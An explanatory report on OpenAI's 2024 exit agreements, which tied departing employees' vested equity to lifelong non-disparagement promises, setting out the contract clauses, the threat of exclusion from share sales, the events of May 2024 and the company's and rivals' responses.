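# OpenAI's 2024 non-disparagement agreements and the threat to former employees' vested equity

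## OpenAI, its case for racing, and the events of May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), published on the news site Vox on 17 May. Within a week OpenAI had apologised, dropped the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from them.

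OpenAI's exit terms drew more attention than such terms would at most companies because of what OpenAI builds and how its leaders defend building it. On a recruitment page that Piper quoted, OpenAI warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI's leaders have argued that they should pursue the technology anyway, partly because somebody else will if they do not. OpenAI gave these exit papers to the people who could compare that argument with what went on inside the company.

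### The company in spring 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages affairs for others, such as a trustee, to put those people's interests first. Company directors ordinarily owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI claimed to owe it to everyone, though most people had no means of enforcing it.

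By 2019 the laboratory's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a company that could take investment and that the nonprofit's board would control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. Everyone who held a stake signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the power to cancel equity obligations "if needed for safety" among the nonprofit's powers. Employees therefore knew that the mission could take priority over their equity, but nothing in these public descriptions suggested that a former employee's opinions about the company might also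 put the equity at risk.

The nonprofit board was meant to be the main check on the company's management. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2023. In November of that year the board did fire him, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors resigned. The directors had used their strongest power and could not keep him out, so when the exit terms came to light six months later, outsiders had reason to doubt how much the formal structure could do on its own.

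In February 2024, a group led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought existing stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, according to *OpenAI valued at 80 billion after deal* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) gave the higher figure in its title. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, in October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit, and the old nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

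### Why OpenAI's leaders said they had to build it

Race reasoning is a developer's argument that it must build powerful AI quickly because less careful developers will do so otherwise. Altman was reasoning this way before OpenAI was founded. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk, later a co-founder, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman also proposed that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit and that staff receive "startup-like compensation", the kind of pay that later gave OpenAI its hold over departing staff.

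OpenAI's leaders later made the first step of the argument in public. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping the technology would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Anyone can dispute this step without special access, since it concerns falling costs, the number of developers and the reach of governments.

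OpenAI's case for racing also holds that it matters who builds AGI. On 18 February 2023 Altman sent Musk a text message, which Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and had begun attacking the company in public. Altman admitted that OpenAI had got some things wrong, but said it had worked hard to do the right thing. He thought its work had kept Google, and every other developer, from heading towards "unilateral control over AGI". Musk answered that the fate of civilisation was at stake, and Altman agreed.

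Altman's argument is hard to put down to flattery, even though he was writing privately to an angry former backer and had every reason to pick the argument Musk would like best. He had written something close to it nearly eight years earlier, before there was a company to defend. The aim had shifted somewhat, however, from having someone better than Google arrive first in the 2015 message to keeping any single developer from having sole control in the 2023 one. A developer can serve the later aim by staying level with its rivals, without beating them. That requires less of OpenAI, but it also makes success harder to judge from outside, because success depends on how far along each developer is and how carefully OpenAI itself behaves.

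OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it must work at the leading edge to deal with AGI's effects, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But it also feared that late-stage development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 the company repeated that it would merge with such an organisation even if investors got nothing.

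A developer that races only because careless rivals would otherwise win has no reason to race against a careful one. The promise in this clause to step aside distinguishes such a developer from one that simply wants to win. But the Charter names nobody outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival is careful enough or close enough, so the promise depends on the judgement and good faith of the people who made it.

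The clause was OpenAI's stated policy when it used the exit terms, and the company had referred to it again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It is less clear whether the clause still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out a new list with no promise to stop competing, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right, but OpenAI has not announced a repeal, and the new principles allow for periods of working with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

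In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also called for "great scrutiny of all efforts attempting to build AGI", which includes its own. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. That duty is not met if nobody can question the explanation, however sincere, or if the powerful party can ignore the judgement. Those who judge also need some information that does not come through the people they are judging.

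### What a departing employee stood to lose, and what they promised

Employees of technology startups often receive much of their pay as equity, a share in the company that can be worth far more than their salary. They earn this equity in stages, and they normally keep the part they have earned, called vested equity, when they leave. Under a four-year schedule, for example, a person who leaves after three years keeps three-quarters of the grant and loses the rest. In a clawback, the company cancels or takes back vested equity. Vox explained in a second report that people in the industry no more expect this than they expect a company to reclaim salary it has already paid.

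In 2024 OpenAI's staff held units instead of ordinary shares. These were interests in a holding company, with a claim on profits up to the cap. According to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed neither the size of the grants nor the caps, so outsiders cannot tell what a typical holding was worth. The October 2025 conversion turned the units into standard equity and removed the cap. By March 2026 a funding round had valued the company at $852 billion, about ten times its early 2024 valuation. Anyone who lost units in spring 2024 would also have lost that growth.

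OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell their units on any trading day, as holders of public shares can. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which a private company lets holders sell. Cyprus Mail reported one in early 2023 at a valuation of around $29 billion and the one led by Thrive a year later. Leaving aside any dilution from new grants, a stake that sold for $1 million in the earlier offer would have sold for somewhat under $3 million in the later one. Such sales may be a former employee's only way to turn years of work into cash, so being shut out of them can hurt nearly as much as a clawback.

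OpenAI's exit papers combined several promises. One was a general release, a signed promise to give up legal claims against an employer, such as claims for unpaid wages or discrimination. Employers often ask for one when somebody leaves, usually in return for severance pay or another benefit the person would not otherwise receive. OpenAI's release had additional terms. NBC Los Angeles, carrying a CNBC report, quoted a company memo acknowledging that staff might have been told to sign a release "that included a non-disparagement provision" to keep their vested units.

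A non-disclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise, and it can cover opinions and facts that are already public. A former employee who called a published OpenAI safety report shoddy would break a non-disparagement agreement without revealing any secret. One who praised an unreleased model and described how it works would break only a non-disclosure agreement. The usual defence of secrecy, that a company must protect its designs or keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, fits non-disclosure but has little obvious bearing on non-disparagement. Some employees seem to have felt this difference at the time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described non-disclosure terms as standard at many technology companies, and reported that some staff objected to tying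 non-disparagement to their shares.

### The events in order

- Week of 13 May 2024: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resign; together they led its team on controlling superintelligent AI.
- 17 May: Vox publishes Piper's first report on the exit terms.
- 18 May: Altman apologises on the social network X and says the company is changing its exit papers.
- 22 May: Vox publishes its second report, based on leaked company documents that bear the signatures of senior executives.
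- 23 May: OpenAI tells former employees that it will not cancel vested units, and releases most of them from their non-disparagement promises.
- 4 June: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask AI companies to stop using such agreements against risk-related criticism; eleven of the thirteen signatories are current or former OpenAI staff.
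- 13 July: a whistleblower complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, becomes public.

The whistleblower complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements was publicised on 13 July 2024, the date of the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, but it had been filed earlier. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair that already referred to a complaint "recently filed". The complaint raised concerns beyond equity. Senator Charles Grassley, who had obtained the letter, wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stifling protected disclosures, which are reports, usually to a public authority, for which the law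 forbids retaliation. An employee who fears losing vested equity for criticising the company in public may well fear the same for talking to a regulator.

### The question, and four answers to it

When leaders justify racing to build dangerous technology, how far do they fail in their duty to answer for it if they silence the insiders best placed to judge that justification? An insider here is a current or former employee who knows from their work what the developer did and why. Two assumptions behind this question are disputed: that the terms silenced anyone who would otherwise have spoken, and that insiders are the best judges of a case for racing, much of which concerns rival companies and governments they have never worked for.

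On the company's view, the threat to equity was a bad clause that its leaders had overlooked, never acted on and removed once they understood it. Employees who objected saw it as a matter of pay, since the company was using money they had already earned to get a promise of silence they had never agreed to give. On the public-duty view, the main wrong was to outsiders, because leaders who ask the world to accept the risks of a race owe it an honest account and cannot give one while they silence the people able to contradict them. The confidentiality view, by contrast, holds that a developer of dangerous technology may properly limit what its insiders say, and that OpenAI's fault, if any, was to go too far and use the wrong means.

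## How the exit terms tied earned equity to silence

All four views rest on readings of company documents, the main ones of which Vox published in May 2024. One is the exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned, with a contract called the General Release attached. The other is the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the holding company for employee equity. The holding-company agreement required departing employees to sign a release to keep their vested units, and the General Release they were given included a promise not to disparage OpenAI.

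### From the grant to the 60-day deadline

Staff held their units in Aestas Management Company, which held an interest in Aestas, LLC. In clause 7.5(e) of the 2023 agreement, OpenAI applied the same rules to each person who held units through the management company, so the extra layer gave staff no protection. Units vested over the usual four years, with none vesting until the first anniversary (clause 7.5(b)).

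When they joined OpenAI, recruits agreed to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their equity units. This comes from Kelsey Piper's account, reproduced in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought. They had little reason to, since a general release ordinarily covers only legal claims.

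When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter confirming their last day of work, which was also the last day their equity units could vest. Much of the letter covered final pay, health insurance and the return of laptops. In one sentence, OpenAI added that section 4 of the unit grant agreements required the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". OpenAI also declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company.

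Clause 7.5(c) of the holding-company agreement applied to these withdrawn members. If a member did not deliver a signed release within 60 days, their units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero (0)", backdated to the day they left. They also had to return any payments they were no longer entitled to because of the backdating. The word "shall" made cancellation the default, so leavers who did not sign lost their units even if OpenAI made no decision to punish them. If an employee died, the estate had the same 60 days to sign.

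The release described in clause 7.5(c) covered claims about matters up to the day of departure, as a release ordinarily does. But it also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI protected a few rights, including rights over anything that happened after the person left, but set no limit on the new duties it might write into the document.

Under clause 7.5(c), OpenAI could have rejected a release drafted by a departing employee's own lawyer, and the employee would then have lost their units unless they won the dispute. A commenter in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, working from contract language posted on Twitter, sensibly read "general release" to mean that leavers could submit a plain release of their own and avoid the non-disparagement terms.

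### What OpenAI asked for in return

Each side to a contract normally gives the other something, which lawyers call "consideration". Under clause 1(a) of the General Release, OpenAI's consideration was letting the employee keep the units that had vested by their last day. OpenAI offered no severance pay or extra vesting. In clause 2, the employee also agreed that they had no right to any other OpenAI equity and that keeping the vested units depended on the release staying in force. The release therefore treated units that someone might have spent four years earning as something they received for signing. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, another thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a lawyer who had not seen the contracts argued that a company cannot attach new terms to equity a person already has a right to unless it offers something new. It is unclear whether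 a court would have agreed.

Some of what the employee gave up is typical of a general release. Under clauses 6 and 7 of OpenAI's document, the employee dropped claims over discrimination, unpaid wages, fraud, whistleblowing and much else, including claims they did not yet know they had. Under clause 5, they could still file charges with a government agency and give it information, but they gave up any money that might result.

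In Clause 14, the employee agreed not to make future "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The law already offers remedies for defamation, which has to be false, but the clause also covered disparaging statements, which can be true. The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, equity holders and affiliates, among others. OpenAI set no end date, so the promise was lifelong.

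The clause was narrower than a ban on all criticism because it covered statements "calculated" to harm OpenAI's reputation. A former researcher who told a newspaper that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests could have argued that she meant to warn the public, not to harm the company. OpenAI made exceptions for obeying the law or a court order and for labour rights that an employee cannot sign away. It made none for safety warnings, so her equity might well have depended on whether her statement counted as "calculated".

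In clause 12, the employee promised to keep OpenAI's "proprietary information" secret. OpenAI defined this to include trade secrets and data, as well as policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies". Together with the non-disparagement promise in clause 14, this left former employees little they could safely say against the company.

The employee also had to keep the terms secret, "now and forever" (clause 10). They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their closest family, but were liable if any of these people told somebody else. Piper reported that merely acknowledging the agreement's existence broke it. Clause 10 in this document covers the terms and does not expressly mention the agreement's existence, but Piper may have meant another version, since Vox later published three. The difference would have mattered little in practice, because a former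 employee who explained her silence by saying she had promised not to criticise OpenAI would have disclosed a term.

Clause 11 tied these promises to the equity. If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover damages, its legal costs and whatever it had given the employee under the agreement, expressly including equity. The units were all it had given. Someone who signed, kept quiet for ten years and then criticised the company therefore risked the same loss as someone who refused to sign at the start. Clause 20 required private arbitration of disputes in San Francisco, and the arbitrator would normally order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

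Parts of the document look like leftovers from a standard form. Two numbered paragraphs are intentionally blank, and clause 11 penalises breaches of "non-competition" obligations although no numbered clause of the release forbids working for a competitor. But clause 1(a), which sets out the consideration, refers specifically to vested units and the grant agreements.

### The powers OpenAI kept over people who signed

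Even if a former employee had signed, clause 7.5(d) of the holding-company agreement let OpenAI reduce their units to zero, including vested ones, at its "sole and absolute discretion" after removing them from membership on certain grounds. Vox summarised this as a power over any employee the company dismissed, but the wording is somewhat narrower. The end of employment is one of the six grounds for removal in clause 7.3(b), but not one of the three that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested units.

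Two of those three grounds are largely technical and concern how the person came to hold the units and how many people shared in them. The other allowed removal for "Cause", or because OpenAI had decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Since OpenAI made that judgement itself, this ground could have covered much of what Vox feared, most obviously the removal of an employee who openly criticised the company. It is less clear that OpenAI could have used it against somebody who had already resigned and so was no longer a member.

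People who left became "assignees" (clause 7.4), with a financial interest in the holding company but no vote and no right to see its books. Under clause 7.8(g), OpenAI could buy out an assignee for cash at "Fair Market Value" at any time. Even at a fair price, the holder would have lost any growth after a forced sale. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that some former employees feared OpenAI could take their units for nothing, because they had sent the US tax authority a document for each grant valuing the units at $0.

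OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. The units were worth $0 when they were granted, but that would have been hard to defend as a fair price soon after outside investors had paid millions for the same kind of unit. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases. One former employee emailed OpenAI in late May to ask when, if ever, it would force such a sale, and he had not received an answer when CNBC published its report on 11 June.

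OpenAI's control over sales probably put the most practical pressure on leavers. Under clause 7.2(a), nobody could transfer units without the company's consent, so a leaver could not freely sell to a private buyer. Under clause 7.9(a), the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity for which Altman signed the agreement, decided the timing and price of tender offers, how many units people could sell, and who could take part.

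OpenAI was already using this discretion to treat former employees differently from current ones. According to an internal document that CNBC obtained, the company had held three rounds of sales since 2021, and former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. People who had gone to competitors could not join the official offer and sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

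OpenAI explained in the document that it used these arrangements to avoid delaying sales by its own staff and to learn how much they wished to sell before committing to terms for leavers. It also had to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer. In earlier rounds this had included details of unannounced deals with Microsoft, which it would not want a competitor's staff to see. These reasons are plausible, although Fortune (2024) later described the old rules as penalising people who joined competitors. Whatever the motive, a leaver who knew that OpenAI already sorted sellers into classes could easily believe that it would exclude one person altogether.

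### Seven days to sign

Departing employees often had much less time to sign than the 60 days in the holding-company agreement. Under clause 24, the General Release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. Missing that deadline did not cancel the units, because the 60 days were still running, but the employee then depended on OpenAI to send another release or accept one the employee had drafted.

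Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired after a week. One departing employee asked for an extra week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative answered that failing to sign "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone and that "we're just doing things by the book".

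A week is a short time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on two dozen clauses. Yet by signing, departing employees declared under clause 9 that they had acted voluntarily and without duress, and that they had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. Under clause 16 they also confirmed that they had relied on no promise outside the written text, so a manager's assurance that OpenAI would never enforce the terms would have helped them little in a later dispute.

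Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One man declined to sign and went to a lawyer, and OpenAI then changed its threat. It had previously made keeping the units conditional on signing. In new documents, it warned him that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sale the company arranged. Piper could not find out who had authorised this.

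CNBC saw the same wording in an exit agreement and found that former employees who wanted to take part in equity sales had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". This is good evidence that the wording existed, though Vox and CNBC may have had the same source. There is less evidence of how often OpenAI applied pressure, since Vox described only a handful of exchanges in detail.

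### Why exclusion works almost like cancellation

A former employee whom OpenAI shut out of every sale would still have been listed in its records as the owner of her units, but she could not have sold them to anyone without the company's consent. She would have kept a right to any profits that the holding company distributed, but OpenAI warned members on the front page of the agreement that the company "may never make a profit" and was free to reinvest all its cash. She would have received money from her units only if OpenAI paid out profits, bought her out, listed its shares on a stock exchange or let her sell after all.

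Someone whom OpenAI shut out of its tender offers in spring 2024 might have been unable to sell for more than two years. In 2026 Calcalist reported that the company was still private, still used tender offers, and was considering delaying the stock market listing for which it had confidentially filed. Even people in good standing had no fixed sale date. Bloomberg reported that the sale OpenAI completed in February 2024 had been due the year before.

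Cancellation ends a holder's claim for good, while a person excluded from sales keeps a claim that can grow. With OpenAI's valuation rising about tenfold in two years, a leaver it excluded could have ended up much better off than one whose units it cancelled, provided that she eventually managed to sell, which nobody could count on in spring 2024. Exclusion was also a more useful way for the company to keep people quiet. Once it has cancelled somebody's units it has nothing left to threaten her with, but if it excludes her instead, it can offer or withhold the chance to sell every year.

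Altman wrote in his apology on 18 May that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity". That would have been true even if the company had barred a former employee from every future sale, because she would still have owned her units. Vox pointed this out and asked OpenAI whether it had barred anyone in this way or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change.

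OpenAI went further in its reply to CNBC, referring to "all eligible current and former employees" and saying that what people had signed on leaving had made no difference. If so, OpenAI never carried out the second threat either, and neither CNBC nor Vox identified anyone the company had shut out for refusing to sign. But OpenAI had promised the same price, not the same amount or date, and the company itself decided who was eligible. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), OpenAI gave former staff the same sales limit as current staff only in June.

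### A worked example

A hypothetical example helps show how these threats affect a leaver's decision. The leaver holds $2 million in vested units. This figure is realistic because Business Insider reported that OpenAI paid a base salary of $300,000 plus around $500,000 a year in units, so four years of units would come to about $2 million before any change in value.

She wants to refuse the release, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI would respond by cancelling her units or shutting her out of sales for good. Treating both as a total loss, she multiplies the chance by the amount at stake. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000, which is more than a year's salary. The cost rises and falls in proportion to the chance:

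| Her estimate of the chance of losing the units | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 |

The expected cost is an average, but this leaver would lose either $2 million or nothing. Most people would pay more than the average to avoid a loss that large, especially when the units are most of what they own, so the table probably understates the pressure to sign.

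Treating a lockout as a total loss slightly overstates the harm, because she might manage to sell the units one day. If she thinks a lockout would destroy only 60% of their value, a 20% chance of one has an expected cost of 0.2 × $1.2 million, or $240,000. That is less than $400,000, but still a lot to pay for the right to criticise a former employer.

She has to weigh this cost against what that right is worth to her. If she would give up at most $50,000 to keep it, she should sign whenever she thinks the chance of losing everything is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $2 million is $50,000. Other people value the right far more, as Daniel Kokotajlo evidently did when he refused to sign. But much of the benefit of an insider's warning goes to people who will never pay her for it, so a leaver who considers only her own finances will put a low value on the right.

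A threat can work in this way even if the company never carries it out, because the leaver decides based on her own estimate of the chance that it will. When she decided, she had a contract under which her units would lapse unless she signed, a letter repeating that condition and perhaps an email warning about her equity. Altman had not yet said publicly that the company had never taken anyone's vested units and never would.

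A record of never cancelling anyone's units would not have shown that the threat was empty. If every departing employee signs and keeps quiet, the company has nobody to punish, so it can truthfully report that it has never cancelled units whether or not it would have carried out the threat. The only informative cases are those of people who refused to sign or broke their promise, and there were few of them.

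This leaver would have struggled to find out about those few. Clause 10 barred people who had signed from describing the terms to colleagues or mentioning that they had negotiated better ones. People who had refused were free to talk, but they had reason to avoid attention while they waited for the next sale. If she had learned that several earlier refusers had kept their units and sold them, she might have cut her estimate of the risk from 20% to 2%. She would then have refused, because the expected cost would have been $40,000, less than the $50,000 she would give up to stay free to speak.

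If she signed, she would face a similar calculation each time she thought of speaking, because OpenAI could recover the units for a breach under clause 11. At a 5% chance of losing them, a critical interview in her first year away would have an expected cost of $100,000. If the units she still held tripled in value, the expected cost would rise to $300,000.

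## The company's view: a clause its leaders missed, never used and removed

OpenAI's leaders called the link between earned equity and silence a mistake, and Altman began explaining it the day after Vox's first report. Zee News' *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity* reproduces part of his post on X, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said should never have been in any document or communication. He added that he had not known this was happening and should have, and that his team had already been correcting the papers for about a month.

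In an internal message leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. He wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and added, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." In a public statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*, he said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us".

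By the company's account, OpenAI was a small laboratory when it wrote its first equity papers in 2019. It included a harsh condition and reused the papers as it grew, without its leaders looking at them again. OpenAI never enforced the condition, and its own staff found the problem before any journalist wrote about it. After the story broke, the chief executive accepted blame within a day and the company dropped the terms within a week.

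Altman also gave up an argument that might have helped OpenAI in court. Recruits had agreed on joining to sign a release when they left, so the company could have argued that their equity had always been conditional and that it was taking nothing from them. By writing "full stop", he made that position very hard to take. A company determined to keep its hold over former staff would probably have tried this argument first. But OpenAI was facing angry employees and bad publicity while rivals wanted to hire the same people, so its quick retreat is weak evidence of what its leaders had known beforehand.

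The history may go back further than 2019, the date Kwon gave. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company had been asking departing employees for a lifelong promise not to criticise it since at least 2017. Both dates could be right, because OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019 and had no shares or units to threaten anyone with. If so, the promise came first, and somebody attached it to equity when OpenAI began to pay staff that way. A lawyer could have done this by carrying over an old form without much thought, or deliberately, having seen how useful the combination would be.

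### Whether OpenAI ever used the clause

As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI is right that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity under the clause, but it did use the threat of cancellation to get people to sign. It put the condition in its exit letter, and its representatives repeated the warning to people who asked for more time. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote a little over a year after leaving that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced.

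Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, is the nearest thing to a counter-example. Fortune described him as voluntarily sacrificing his equity to avoid being bound. Engadget reported that at least one former employee said refusing had cost them vested equity worth several times their family's net worth, and that it was unclear whether they would get it back. But Kokotajlo had left only that spring, and under the holding-company agreement a leaver's units lapsed 60 days after departure. He may well have believed his equity was gone before OpenAI had reached the point of cancelling it. Altman's statement and Kokotajlo's account can therefore both be honest.

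The claim that OpenAI never used the clause is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody had noticed it. OpenAI told Vox that it had not taken vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", so at least some people had left without signing. If any of them kept their units past the 60-day deadline, despite the automatic cancellation in clause 7.5(c), there are two likely explanations. Somebody at OpenAI may have known about the clause and decided not to apply it. Or the staff who kept the equity records may never have checked them against the contract, which is quite possible in a company growing that fast. OpenAI did not say which explanation was correct, or how many people had refused to sign.

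### How ordinary the promise was

One defence of OpenAI is that companies routinely ask people for silence. IT Brew (2024) reported that non-disclosure agreements are widespread in technology, and cited a 2018 survey of tens of thousands of workers by Blind, an anonymous workplace network, in which over 15% said that such an agreement had silenced them. This evidence is only loosely related to what OpenAI did, because the survey asked about non-disclosure, not non-disparagement. People who had signed a non-disparagement promise but never wanted to criticise their employer would also have had no reason to say they had been silenced. Blind's users may have more complaints than most workers.

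In the summer of 2024, members of LessWrong discussed severance deals that offer departing employees extra money for signing a non-disparagement promise. One founder called such clauses very standard and mentioned the severance templates they had received for their own startup. Another writer said their company paid fairly generous severance to people it dismissed or laid off, on condition that they did not speak badly of it. The writer said that most people in that position preferred to sign, and that the clause had probably prevented a few unfair accusations.

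Another commenter explained why a company might want this protection even if it had done nothing wrong. Justifying a dismissal in court is expensive, and answering a former employee's accusations in public may create new legal trouble. A promise of silence avoids both problems. But the commenter pointed out that someone who wants to criticise the company can refuse, and usually gives up only a few weeks' or months' salary they had not yet earned.

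The discussion had started with Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and develops the Claude AI models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed there that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had come to recognise that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. That was nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff, so Anthropic was probably reacting at least partly to OpenAI's trouble.

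McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. Another forum member objected that the agreements they knew of had plainly forbidden people to mention the clause. McCandlish then wrote that everyone could now talk about having signed, whatever their agreement had said, but that Anthropic would keep honouring obligations such as those in mutual agreements, in which each side promises not to criticise the other.

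Anthropic's admission somewhat supports OpenAI's case. A rival that had built its reputation on safety had also asked departing employees by default not to disparage it, and apparently not to disclose that agreement. If Anthropic's leaders could let a standard form conflict with their stated mission for years, OpenAI's leaders could plausibly have done the same.

On equity, however, McCandlish's comparison counts against OpenAI. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity and that doing so "would be highly unusual". He had an interest in distancing his company from a competitor under criticism, but Vox's reporting supports him. One of the four employment and labour law experts Piper consulted, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

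The two practices differ most clearly in what happens to someone who refuses to sign. Suppose a company offers a departing engineer $40,000 for a promise not to criticise it, and she already owns $2 million in vested shares. She has $2.04 million if she signs and $2 million if she refuses. Under OpenAI's terms, she would have had $2 million if she signed and perhaps nothing if she refused. Ordinary severance deals are open to criticism too, since an engineer with no savings might feel pressed by the $40,000, but in those deals the company pays for silence with its own money. The argument from common practice therefore defends the promise OpenAI asked for but does little to defend how it got people to agree.

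### Whose signatures were on the documents

If cancelling vested equity was so unusual, a leader who read the papers should have noticed it. On 22 May 2024 Vox published documents signed by four OpenAI executives, which cast doubt on Altman's claim that he hadn't known. The executives had signed different documents, and a careful reader would have learned something different from each.

| Who signed | Document | What a careful reader would have learned |
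|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Holding-company agreement, 10 April 2023 | Vested units lapse unless the leaver signs a release acceptable to OpenAI, and OpenAI decides who may sell |
| Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Exit letter | Leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units |
| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | General Release | Leavers keep their vested units in return for, among other things, a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI |

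Altman's signature appeared three times on the last page of the holding-company agreement, and Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he knew about the threat to equity. That suspicion is reasonable, but the signatures show that he had authority to bind the company and chose to do so, not that he read every clause. The 2023 agreement was an amended version of an earlier one, and Kwon had dated the equity provision to 2019, so the clause may have come over from the older text while everyone was focused on the new terms. Chief executives sign many long contracts on their lawyers' assurance that they are in order.

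Even if Altman had read clause 7.5(c) closely, he would not have learned from it that a former employee could lose millions for criticising OpenAI, because the clause did not mention criticism. He would also have had to know what the company put in the General Release.

Altman apologized for the threat to cancel equity, which he said he had not known was in OpenAI's papers. Clause 7.5(c) made that threat, in a contract he had signed thirteen months earlier. Before running OpenAI full-time he had led Y Combinator, a well-known investor in startups, and he would have known how seriously staff at young companies take vested equity. This makes it likelier that he would have remembered the clause if he had read it, and less excusable that he did not read it.

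Kwon's position is harder to defend. The exit letter, which went out under his name to people who resigned, was much shorter than the holding-company agreement and plainly stated the condition on vested units. He may not have signed each copy himself, because companies often add an executive's signature to form letters automatically. But he could still be expected to have read, at least once, a letter that hundreds of people might eventually receive under his name.

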